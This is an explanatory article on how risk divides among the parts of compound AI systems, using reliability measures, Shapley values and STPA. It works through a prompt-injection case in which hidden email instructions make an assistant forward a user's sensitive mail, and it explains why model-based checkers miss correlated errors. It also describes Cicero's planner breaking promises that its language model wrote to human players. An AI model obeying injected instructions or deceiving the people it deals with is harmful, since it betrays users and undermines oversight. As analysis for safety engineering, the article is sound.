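# How risk is divided among the parts of AI systems that combine language models with planners, tools and specialist software

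## What compound AI systems are and where their risks arise

A compound AI system does its task through several interacting parts, at least one of which is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The other parts may include a search engine, a planning algorithm, a library of other AI models, or chemistry software connected to a laboratory robot. Each separable part, including the language model, is called a component. The language model on its own, before anyone builds it into a larger system, is called the base model.

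Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) popularised the term in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an essay on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. They defined such a system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components". Their definition is slightly wider than the one above because it also covers repeated calls to a single model. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent systems", "language model pipelines" and "language model programs".

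Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace the term to the Berkeley essay and write a compound system as a function, f(L, C, D). L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, and D is the design, meaning how the developer connects the parts and in what order they run. The notation is schematic and isn't used for calculation, but it lists the design separately from the parts. Two systems with identical models and tools can differ in the harm they can do, for instance because one asks a person before it sends an email and the other doesn't.

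### Why developers build them

A language model's knowledge ends with its training data, so developers add a search component that fetches current documents. It does arithmetic by generating text, so they add a program that runs code or manipulates symbols exactly. It can't act outside the conversation, so they connect it to email, calendars or payment systems.

Developers also add components to check a model's work, and the gains can be large. In a hypothetical case from Zaharia and colleagues, a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%, while sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. They also cite AlphaCode 2, a Google system that generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and then filtered them. A published test score can also reflect a system rather than the model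 alone. Google reported that its Gemini model scored 90.04% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using a procedure that sampled 32 answers and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. With a conventional prompt, the same model scored 83.7%.

Developers also build compound systems to gain more control over a model's behavior. They can filter its outputs or restrict which files it sees, and both are easier than training a model never to misbehave. But safeguards can also have unintended effects. The essay warns that a chatbot combined with a content filter can have security weaknesses that neither model has alone.

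### The components

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) give the standard formula for the probability of an output given a prompt. Written out token by token, for a prompt x and an output of N tokens, it is:

$$P(\text{output} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_N \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{N-1})$$

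Here y₁ is the first token of the output, y₂ the second, and so on. The model computes each factor on the right from numbers fixed during training. At each step the base model only assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that the model has no memory between calls and no loop.

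Developers then train the model further to refuse harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional form of this training for OpenAI's models, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. The researchers found this method brittle when intent is unclear, and poorly suited to subjects such as biology, where a general answer is safe but a detailed one may not be. Their alternative trains the model on whether its answer is safe. Under either method, the model can respond only to the text it receives, so it will probably refuse little of a harmful project that is split into innocent-looking requests. A database or a program that predicts chemical reactions has no refusal training and will process any input it gets, unless someone has written a check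 into it.

The link between the model and such programs is the tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, illustrates it with a question about the weather in Paris:

1. The developer's application sends the model the question, along with a description of a weather tool that takes a location.
2. The model returns a short structured text that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location.
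3. The application runs the weather code and gets back 25 degrees.
4. The application sends that result to the model, together with everything that came before.
5. The model writes a sentence for the user.

The model has run nothing. It produced a piece of text, and other software treated that text as an instruction. (With built-in tools such as web search, the model's provider runs the code instead of the developer.)

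The harness is the set of prompts and software around a language model that gives it context, tools, memory and permissions. Some engineers call this a "scaffold", while others use that word only for the instructions and use "harness" for the loop that executes them. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment, which is the files, browsers and databases the system acts on, and from the platform, which is the commercial channel through which a customer gets it.

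Several other components are common in these systems. A planner is an algorithm that compares possible courses of action and selects one. A checker accepts or rejects what another component proposes; it may be a proof engine, a set of tests or a second language model. Domain software is specialist software for one field, such as chemistry. A model hub is a public library of trained models that anyone can call or download. Hugging Face's hub grew from 160,000 repositories of generative models in January 2023 to 1.57 million in November 2024, according to company figures cited in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025).

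A compound system also needs something to determine the order of its steps. Lin and colleagues call a system a workflow if the developer fixes the steps in advance. To repair a software bug, for example, the code prompts the model first for the files that look suspect, then for the suspect passages, and then for several candidate repairs. In an agent, the model gets a terminal and a goal and acts as the controller, meaning that its output determines each next step.

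### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an employee who asks an AI agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. With a few details filled in, the request might travel like this:

1. The harness receives the employee's sentence and a set of photos. It adds standing instructions (never submit a claim without confirmation) and a list of tools, and passes the text to the language model.
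2. The language model returns a tool call that asks for the contents of the first photo.
3. The harness sends the photo to a text-recognition model, which returns a vendor and an amount. The harness appends both to the running text and repeats this for the other photos.
4. The language model receives the longer text and returns a draft claim, with each expense in a category. The harness shows the draft to the employee, who approves it.
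5. The harness passes the claim to the company's expense software under the employee's login. The software compares the hotel charge with the nightly cap and returns a rejection. It is the checker here.
6. The language model receives the rejection. Nothing in its text states the cap, so it returns a question: may it open the expense policy on the shared drive?
7. The employee agrees, the harness fetches the policy, and the language model returns a corrected claim. After a second approval, the expense software accepts the claim and records it.

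The text-recognition model received a picture and had no information about the trip. The expense software received a completed form. Only the running text, which the harness keeps and the language model reads, contained the purpose of the task. The only lasting effect, an entry in the company's accounts, occurred in a component that contains no AI. Anthropic similarly notes that, in testing such systems, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

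### Four roles for the language model

The language model in the expense example picks most of the steps, but in other systems it does less, or does something quite different. In Cicero, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, a planner selects the moves and a language model talks to the other players. AlphaGeometry, Google's system for solving olympiad geometry problems, uses a language model to suggest constructions and a symbolic engine to work out what follows from them. In HuggingGPT, the language model assigns tasks to other models from a hub. In ChemCrow and Coscientist, it operates chemistry tools, which in some experiments included laboratory robots.

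| Role of the language model | Who selects the action | Who carries it out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker for a planner | The planner | The game software makes the move; the language model writes the messages | Cicero |
| Proposer of plans | The language model suggests; a checker accepts or rejects | Whatever component executes an accepted plan | AlphaGeometry |
| Controller of other models | The language model | The models that it calls | HuggingGPT |
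| Operator of domain software | The language model | Chemistry software and, where connected, a robot | ChemCrow, Coscientist |

The boundaries between these roles are not sharp. With a confirmation step, a person makes part of the selection instead of the language model, and one language model can fill several roles in the same system.

### Accident, misuse and manipulation

A user may ask the system for something harmful, which is misuse. The system may do damage that nobody asked for, which is an accident. Or a third party may make the system act against its user by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the system reads. This is manipulation, and the usual technique is called prompt injection. "Accident" is an imperfect term because it also has to cover what Liu calls goal-pursuit drift, in which an agent carries on after its operator's intent has changed.

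OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) divides the risks of Operator, an agent that used websites by clicking and typing, in nearly the same way. On misuse, the model refused 97% of the tasks in an internal test of illicit activities, and OpenAI separately blocked the agent from some websites. On accidents, the model made 13 errors on 100 everyday tasks when run without safeguards. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Asking the user to confirm important actions cut this risk by about 90%. On manipulation, OpenAI built 31 prompt-injection scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them with no protection, 47% with protective prompting alone, and 23% against the final version of the model.

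These numbers describe an early system, and the injection scenarios had worked on older versions of the model, so 62% does not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The sources of the reductions are more informative. Most of the reduction in accidents came from putting a person between the model's choice and its effect. For injection, a different prompt helped somewhat, and changes to the model helped more. A single figure for "the risk of the model" would not show these differences.

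### Capability, decision and access

A component can supply three things that a harmful act needs: the knowledge or skill to do it (capability), the choice to do it over the alternatives (decision), and the connection through which it affects the world (access).

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, makes a similar division. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer chose a plug-in that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions, and the language model follows them, having the system search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The entry identifies three faults. The plug-in has a function it doesn't need (excessive functionality), the login allows more than reading (excessive permissions), and no person approves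 outgoing mail (excessive autonomy). These correspond roughly to capability, access and decision, though a send function is arguably as much access as capability. OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its 2026 ranking, the first to weigh expert opinion against a large body of incident data.

Correcting any one of the three faults would have stopped the theft. None of these corrections changes the language model, even though it is the component the attacker fooled. A model that ignored the hidden instructions would also have stopped the theft. So it isn't obvious how much of the blame to assign to the model, and there are some grounds for assigning it all of the blame or none.

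The source of the risk is clearer in other cases. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how ChatGPT exposed some users' chat histories to other people because of a flaw in an open-source software library, with no contribution from the language model. By contrast, when a chatbot with no tools explains a dangerous procedure from its training data, the model supplies the capability and picks the answer, and the user has to find the access needed to carry it out. Cui and colleagues sort 12 types of risk by module (input, language model, toolchain and output) and trace a privacy leak to three of the four at once. Their classification helps engineers find where a risk arises but doesn't measure how much each module contributed.

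François and colleagues argue that safety is at least as much a property of the system as of the model, though they still call the base model's safety crucial. Anthropic likewise argues that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undermine the safety of a well-trained model. Anthropic has some interest in this view because it sells models to companies that configure their own tools, but the mailbox case supports it. The same base model may account for very little of the risk in one system and most of it in another, depending on the planner, tools, checkers and permissions around it and on how the developer has joined them.

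## Measuring how much risk one component adds

Suppose a system has two components that fail independently, the first with probability p on any given task and the second with probability q. Risk here means the probability that the task ends in harm. The risk each component adds depends on whether one failure is enough to cause harm.

### One failure or two

Consider an assistant that handles confidential files. Its language model might send a file to the wrong person, and a bug in its mail software might expose the same file. Either failure causes harm. The task ends safely only if neither occurs, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the risk is

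$$R_{\text{either}} = 1-(1-p)(1-q) = p + q - pq$$

In another system, the language model proposes a harmful action with probability p, and a checker lets it through with probability q. Harm now requires both failures:

$$R_{\text{both}} = pq$$

To find how strongly the risk responds to the first component, hold q fixed and differentiate with respect to p:

$$\frac{\partial R_{\text{either}}}{\partial p} = 1-q \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial R_{\text{both}}}{\partial p} = q$$

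Reliability engineers call this derivative the component's Birnbaum importance, after Zygmund William Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. In his lecture slides *Component Importance*, Marvin Rausand shows that it also equals the probability that the system is in a state where this component decides the outcome. In the system with a checker, the language model decides the outcome only when the checker would miss an error, which has probability q.

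Say that p is 0.10 and the developer retrains the model until p is 0.05. Both risk formulas are linear in p, so the risk falls by exactly 0.05 times the derivative:

| Failure probability of the other component | Risk removed if either failure causes harm | Risk removed if both must fail |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.02 | 4.9 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| q = 0.5 | 2.5 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |

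The retraining is the same in all four cells, but it removes almost no risk when the system has a good checker, because little risk was left.

Even in this small system, which component matters more depends on the measure. With p still at 0.10 for the model and q at 0.02 for the checker, the risk is 0.2%. The checker has the higher Birnbaum importance (0.10 against 0.02). Rausand also defines improvement potential, the risk that would disappear if a component became perfect. This is equal for the two components, since perfecting either one removes the whole 0.2%. A third measure, risk achievement worth, is the risk when a component is certain to fail, divided by the present risk. It is 50 for the checker and 10 for the model. This measure is useful to a developer considering switching the checker off to save time or money.

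### When failures are correlated

All of this assumed independence. Without it, the risk in the system with a checker is p multiplied by the checker's miss rate on the particular mistakes that this model makes. That rate can be very different from the checker's miss rate in general. Suppose a developer tests the checker on a standard set of harmful actions and measures q = 0.02. But the checker is the same language model with a different prompt, and it misses half of its own mistakes. The risk is then 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%, which is 25 times the 0.2% that the developer calculated. (Where either failure causes harm, correlation reduces the risk, because the failures tend to fall on the same tasks.)

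Correlation between failures matters more as the number of safeguards grows. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If they are perfectly correlated, that probability is still 0.1, so nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

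Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who tested the assumption that programs written by different people to do the same job fail independently, and found that it did not hold. The paper also mentions the beta factor, a standard correction for failures with a common cause. In its simplest form, beta is the share of a component's failures that also affect a second component doing the same job. Two components that each fail on 1% of tasks would both fail on one task in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but on about one in 900 with a beta of 0.1.

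Using a different language model as the checker helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. The study also used some models to grade others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The 60% figure comes from exam questions, not harmful actions, so it shouldn't go into a risk formula, but it does make independence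 a poor default assumption. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of model, one built for grading.

A checker might also pass a model's errors because it passes nearly everything. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, has a good design for separating this leniency from shared errors. The models judge only wrong answers, so every acceptance is an error. Each model judges answers from every model, including itself, without knowing which one wrote them. A regression then adjusts for how lenient each checker is and how persuasive each model's wrong answers are. Any extra acceptance that remains when a model judges its own answers is due to shared errors.

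*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten frontier models apply the same standards when producing work and when checking it. Each model was asked to produce something with a given property and then to judge whether its own output had it. The more consistent models were also more prone to mistakes that physicians had confirmed in a set of clinical cases. This is a correlation across ten models in one field, but it is enough to show that a self-checking model's consistency is no substitute for measuring its miss rate.

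The miss rate also changes when the developer replaces the model being checked. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. Stronger models' errors were harder to catch because the reasoning around them was coherent, while weaker models' solutions tended to contain contradictions. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found something similar in advanced mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worse at spotting errors in its own answers than in those of the other two models. A better model can therefore lower p while raising q. If p falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the risk stays at 2%. An estimate based on the Birnbaum importance, which holds q fixed, would show the risk falling to 1%.

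### Marginal contributions and Shapley values

A more direct approach is to run the whole system with and without a component and count the harmful outcomes. Write v(S) for the risk of a system that contains the set of components S. The marginal contribution of component i to that system is

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

This needs no assumption about independence, but the answer depends on what else is in S. Suppose a system has a language model and a set of tools. The risk is zero with neither, 2% with the model alone (it sometimes gives dangerous advice), 1% with the tools alone (a person can misuse them directly) and 20% with both. The model adds 2 points to an empty system but 19 points to one that already has the tools. The tools add 1 point to an empty system and 18 points to one that already has the model.

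If the two components didn't affect each other, the combined risk would be about 3%. The other 17 points are the interaction effect:

$$20 - 2 - 1 = 17$$

Measuring each component's contribution when it is added last does not work either, because the two contributions, 19 and 18 points, add up to 37, while the total risk is only 20.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over every order in which the components could arrive. Here there are two orders:

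| Order | Model adds | Tools add |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then tools | 2 | 18 |
| Tools first, then model | 19 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10.5 | 9.5 |

The two averages sum to exactly 20. For n components, which together form the set N, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which the members of S, and no other components, come before i. An exact calculation requires v for every subset of components, so five components require 32 versions of the system and ten require 1,024.

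The argument for using this average is that no other rule has all four of these properties. The shares sum to the total. Two components that contribute equally to every subset get equal shares. A component that never changes the risk gets zero. If the risk is the sum of two kinds of harm, each component's share of the risk is the sum of its shares of the two harms. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) relies on these properties to divide the risk of an extreme event, measured against a safe baseline, among the individual actions of many agents.

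When risks multiply, as they do with a checker, it can make more sense to divide the logarithm of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this method to divide the increase in modelled harm due to AI among factors in a cyberattack. For example, if AI makes attempts ten times as frequent and success twice as likely, harm rises twentyfold. The logarithm of 10 is about 77% of the logarithm of 20, so the number of attempts accounts for 77% of the increase and the success rate for 23%.

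### Two studies of agent components

Two studies have computed Shapley values for the components of language-model agents. Both measured task performance rather than harm, so they are useful here mainly as trials of the method.

In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, each a language model in a different role. The baseline used a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all four. They then replaced it with a second model in every possible combination of roles, which gives 16 versions of the agent, and repeated this for nine models on more than 1,500 tasks.

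With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four roles, success at proving theorems rose from 5% to 85%, and the action module accounted for 66 of those 80 points. On command-line tasks, success rose by 60 points, of which the reasoning module accounted for 46 and the action module for only 7. The two models were the same in both cases, so a module's share depends on the kind of task. Results for individual modules also call for some caution. Upgrading only the planning module lowered success in algebra from 21.6% to 18.4%, although the paper describes this as an improvement.

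Ming Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, kept the language model fixed and varied the harness. The five components were instructions for planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, each of them a block of text in the prompt. Ming Liu tested all 32 subsets with Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the Shapley values were:

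| Component | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

Planning made this agent worse on average. Over ten runs, it scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components, so the simpler version did 32% better. Ming Liu calls this cross-component interference.

The interference shrank in stronger models. The best subset beat the full set by 19% with Llama 3.1 70B, and there was no measurable difference with Claude Haiku 4.5. The trend is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only the smallest model had repeated runs on this comparison, and the 19% gap isn't statistically significant. The ranking of models by strength is also uncertain, since the best version of the 70B agent scored 0.441 on this task and Haiku scored at most 0.398. A model that handles a crowded prompt better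 isn't necessarily safer. In the invented example above, the 17 points of interaction could well grow with a stronger model, because it would use the tools better.

Two of the study's findings seem to conflict. A simple additive model, which gives each component a fixed effect regardless of which others are present, explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores and predicts left-out scores better than a model with pairwise interactions. Yet the effect of some components appears to change sign depending on the others. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to planning, reflection and tool use raised the score by 0.094.

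Tool use accounts for most of the additive fit. Subsets with it averaged 0.204 and those without it averaged 0.043, a difference that alone explains about 86% of the variation in the published scores. The other four components explain only about two-fifths of the rest, so interactions matter more to someone choosing among agents that all have tools. But the evidence for sign changes is weaker than it looks. The gain of 0.094 depends on a score of 0.254 from a single run, and the same combination averaged 0.170 over ten runs. Most of the 20 largest violations of the usual pattern of diminishing returns were sign changes, and none of the 20 is statistically significant on its own after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evidence therefore supports a large effect from tool use but provides little information about the finer interactions.

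A component's Shapley value for performance can also differ from its share of the risk. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found agents that contributed little to the work but, because of their position in the system, could make all of it fail when attacked. A mail plug-in that an assistant rarely uses might have a Shapley value near zero for performance and a large one for leaked data. To measure risk, a researcher would have to replace the task score with a count of harmful outcomes, as some experiments that swap models and harnesses do.

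### The choice of baseline

A Shapley value always divides the difference between the full system and some baseline, and there is rarely an obvious baseline. In the invented example it was a system with no model and no tools. But a developer is more often choosing between two models than between a model and nothing. Suppose that a safer model is available, with a risk of 1% alone and 8% with the tools. The current model still has a risk of 2% alone and 20% with the tools. Now there are 19 points to divide, between the choice of the current model and the addition of the tools:

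$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(2-1)+(20-8)] = 6.5 \qquad \phi_{\text{tools}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[(8-1)+(20-2)] = 12.5$$

The model has the larger share of the risk in the first result and the tools have the larger share in the second, although the system on sale is the same. Both results are correct. The first measures the risk added by building the system, and the second measures the risk added by this model and these tools compared with a safer model without tools.

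In both studies, a component's measured contribution depends on the baseline it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues repeated one set of tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline, the Shapley values shifted. By chance, half of the pairs of models would have kept the same order. For the reasoning module 92% did, but for reflection only 58%. In Ming Liu's experiment, the text that introduced the tools also contained the instruction for submitting an answer. An agent without that text had no standard way to submit its work, so some of the +0.177 comes from being able to submit an answer at all, as Ming Liu acknowledges.

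### The equal split

The 17 points of interaction were split equally between the model (2 + 8.5) and the tools (1 + 8.5). This split comes from the rule that components with equal contributions get equal shares, not from anything about the system. The rule is a reasonable convention for dividing profits, but a more doubtful one for dividing responsibility. If a company had first run the model as a plain chatbot and then connected the tools, it would be natural to say that connecting them added 18 points. The average gives a lower figure because it also includes the order in which the tools came first, even though that never happened.

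The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the components. Suppose some harm occurs only when the model, a program that reads mail and a program that sends mail are all present. Each gets a third of the risk, but the model's share rises to half if the analyst treats the two mail programs as a single component. For these reasons it's usually better to publish the underlying figures (2, 1 and 20) and the interaction of 17 than the shares alone. Readers can calculate the shares from the figures, but not the other way round.

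### Accidents in which nothing fails

Systems theorists object to dividing risk among components at all. They argue that safety arises from how the parts interact, and that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, described in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), is a standard example of an accident in which every component worked as specified. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the feet picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer. The computer registered this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. It hit the ground at 80 km/h. In the formulas above, the sensors and the computer would each have a failure probability of zero, so their calculated risk would also be zero.

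The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions under which engineers can analyse parts separately and combine the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and engineers must be able to examine interactions two at a time. Compound AI systems break most of these conditions. A language model's output depends on everything the harness has added to the text so far, including the results of the model's earlier actions.

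Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reviews a larger example, the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after replacing its catalyst, and the two reacted, which everyone had believed impossible. An automatic system then correctly closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. None of the plant's physical safety devices had failed. Earlier tests had shown the catalyst to be safe with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated them after its composition changed.

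Leveson concludes that engineers should treat safety as a control problem. They should state the limits the system must stay within and ask whether its controls can enforce them. She defines risk by the strength of those controls rather than the probability of failures.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the hazard analysis built on this view. Leveson and Thomas set out four steps:

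1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the whole system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part and what feedback comes back.
3. They go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could go wrong on its way to being carried out.

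In the third step there are four ways for a command to be unsafe. Applied to the agent that submits an employee's travel expenses, they might look like this:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | The agent never submits the claim, and the deadline passes |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The agent submits a claim that the employee hasn't approved |
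| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent submits the claim before it has read the last receipt |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps its access to the shared drive after the claim is settled |

The fourth step might reveal the following case for the second row. The employee approves a draft, but the expense software rejects it. The language model then corrects an amount, and the harness submits the new version under the old approval. The correction was sensible, the harness had an approval on file, and the form was valid, but nobody had specified that an approval lapses when the claim changes. The remedy is to constrain the harness so that an approval covers only the exact claim the employee saw.

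Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to a real compound system, their own tool for drafting hazard analyses. They treated the language model, the checks on its output, the comparison between models, the export function and the engineer as controllers. One problem they found occurred even though the models and the comparison each worked as intended. The tool compared two models' analyses by matching item names, so it reported complete disagreement when the models used different names for the same items. The team changed the comparison to match items by meaning, and also blocked the tool from emailing reports with unresolved errors.

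STPA is harder to compare with older methods, because much of the favourable evidence comes from its developers. Leveson describes the comparison she considers best, which involved one real fertiliser plant. An experienced team using HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method, produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. She reports that a separate STPA team, which also didn't know about the fire, considered causes that the first team had neglected.

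### What the numbers can still do

STPA produces a list of things that could go wrong and constraints to prevent them. It doesn't estimate how much risk each constraint removes, so a developer with time for only two of ten fixes still has to choose which two to make. Rausand recommends importance measures for roughly this purpose, to rank components coarsely and to identify where better data or a closer review would be most useful. Most of the objections above don't rule out this limited use.

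The systems-theory objection also applies more to some measures than to others. It rules out calculations that start from p and q, because on that view accidents can happen without any component failing. A marginal contribution measured by testing the whole system doesn't require any component to fail. The tester counts the claims submitted without valid approval, first with the old harness and then with one in which approvals lapse. The difference is the contribution of the lapse rule. The result is accurate only if the tests include claims that change after approval. STPA is a good way to discover that they should, and Leveson and Thomas list test-case design among its uses.

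Rare harms are hard to measure with any of these methods. If a system's true risk is 0.2%, a thousand test runs will produce about two harmful outcomes. If a new checker halves that risk, a thousand runs with it will produce about one. That difference is smaller than the ordinary variation between two batches of runs on the same system. Testing a full set of 32 subsets would multiply the number of runs without making any single comparison more precise. For rare and serious harms, a developer can therefore measure a large interaction, like the jump from 3% to 20% in the invented example, with far fewer runs than it would need to measure the value of one more safeguard on a system that is already fairly safe.

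## A language model that speaks for a game planner: Cicero

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, is a good first case for dividing risk among components because its developers, and later outside researchers, tested it with parts removed. The risk is deception. Cicero's language model wrote promises to human players, and a separate planner chose the moves that kept or broke them.

### The game

Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power in the years before the First World War. They move armies and fleets around a map of 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. When two units contest a region, the one with more support from other units wins, and equal support produces a standoff. Players make little progress alone and often need support from a rival, so they negotiate privately in pairs before each turn. Their agreements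 are not binding, and everyone submits orders at the same moment, so players find out who kept their word only after committing to their own moves.

Most games end without an outright winner. In the online league where Cicero played, games stopped after eight game years, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. With seven players, the average share is 14.3%.

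### Choosing a move

Planning begins with a forecast. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained a model on human games to predict what orders people submit, given the board and the messages they have exchanged. For each player i, the model gives a probability for every plausible set of orders. This is called the anchor policy, τᵢ. On its own it is a poor guide, because a model that only imitates people also picks up accidental links between what they write and what they do. The planner therefore assumes that each player wants a good result as well as playing like a typical human. It looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

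$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here uᵢ is the player's expected final score when the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far πᵢ departs from the anchor policy, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. When λ is large, the forecast stays close to what a person would probably do after such a conversation, but when it is small, the forecast is that the player will do whatever maximizes the expected score.

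The expected score comes from a value function, a neural network that Meta trained by having the system play against copies of itself. Earlier agents that learned the game through self-play alone, without human data, played in ways that didn't fit the norms of potential human allies, so Meta used a similar penalty during training to keep the system's play close to human play. The value function receives the board and recent orders, but none of the messages.

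Cicero then selects its own orders. These are the aᵢ that maximise

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

An example shows how much a promise counts in this sum, where scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose Cicero has promised to stay out of a region, and the anchor policy therefore makes staying out 20 times as likely as moving in. The promise adds 0.003 × ln 20, or about 0.009, to the value of staying out. The planner will break the promise if moving in raises the expected final score by more than 0.9 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly report that Cicero preferred actions consistent with the dialogue when several actions had similar values.

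The planner used λ values from 0.001 to 0.3 to forecast what other players would do. It generally predicted that they would stick to the conversation more closely than Cicero did.

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero is playing France and has offered England a truce. If England accepts, the planner forecasts an English retreat with 85% probability, and Cicero pulls back. If England's reply is hostile, the planner forecasts an attack with about 90% probability, and Cicero attacks first. If England accepts on condition that Cicero vacate two exposed positions, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place. A message can change the planner's forecast, but the planner still rejects a proposal with a low expected score.

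### Turning the move into a message

The planner passes the language model an intent, which is a set of planned orders for Cicero and for the player who will receive the message. Cicero's orders are the move it currently plans to make. For the recipient, the planner chooses, from the orders they might plausibly give, the ones that would benefit Cicero most. The intent also covers the next turn or so, but those orders come from a model that imitates people, not from the planner. The language model, a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, then writes a message that fits the intent. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the message might ask for that support.

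To train the dialogue model to follow intents, Meta had to label nearly 13 million messages from human games with the plans behind them. Players lie and change their minds, so the orders they went on to give were unreliable labels. Meta trained another model to infer the orders from the conversation, and excluded the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from that model's training data. A lie would therefore tend to be labelled with the move the player promised rather than the one they made. The dialogue model learns from this data to announce whatever plan it receives.

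Filters then reject unsuitable messages. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as a reference to the wrong country. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, and in a small test it caught 65% of the messages that didn't match the plan. A value filter estimates how each of eight candidate messages would change the recipient's play. If the candidates differ enough, it discards the three that are worst for Cicero. Meta added the value filter because the dialogue model had learned to announce its plans and sometimes revealed them to the player Cicero was about to attack.

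The planner runs again each time Cicero sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, Cicero submits the orders that it computed last.

### The 2022 tests

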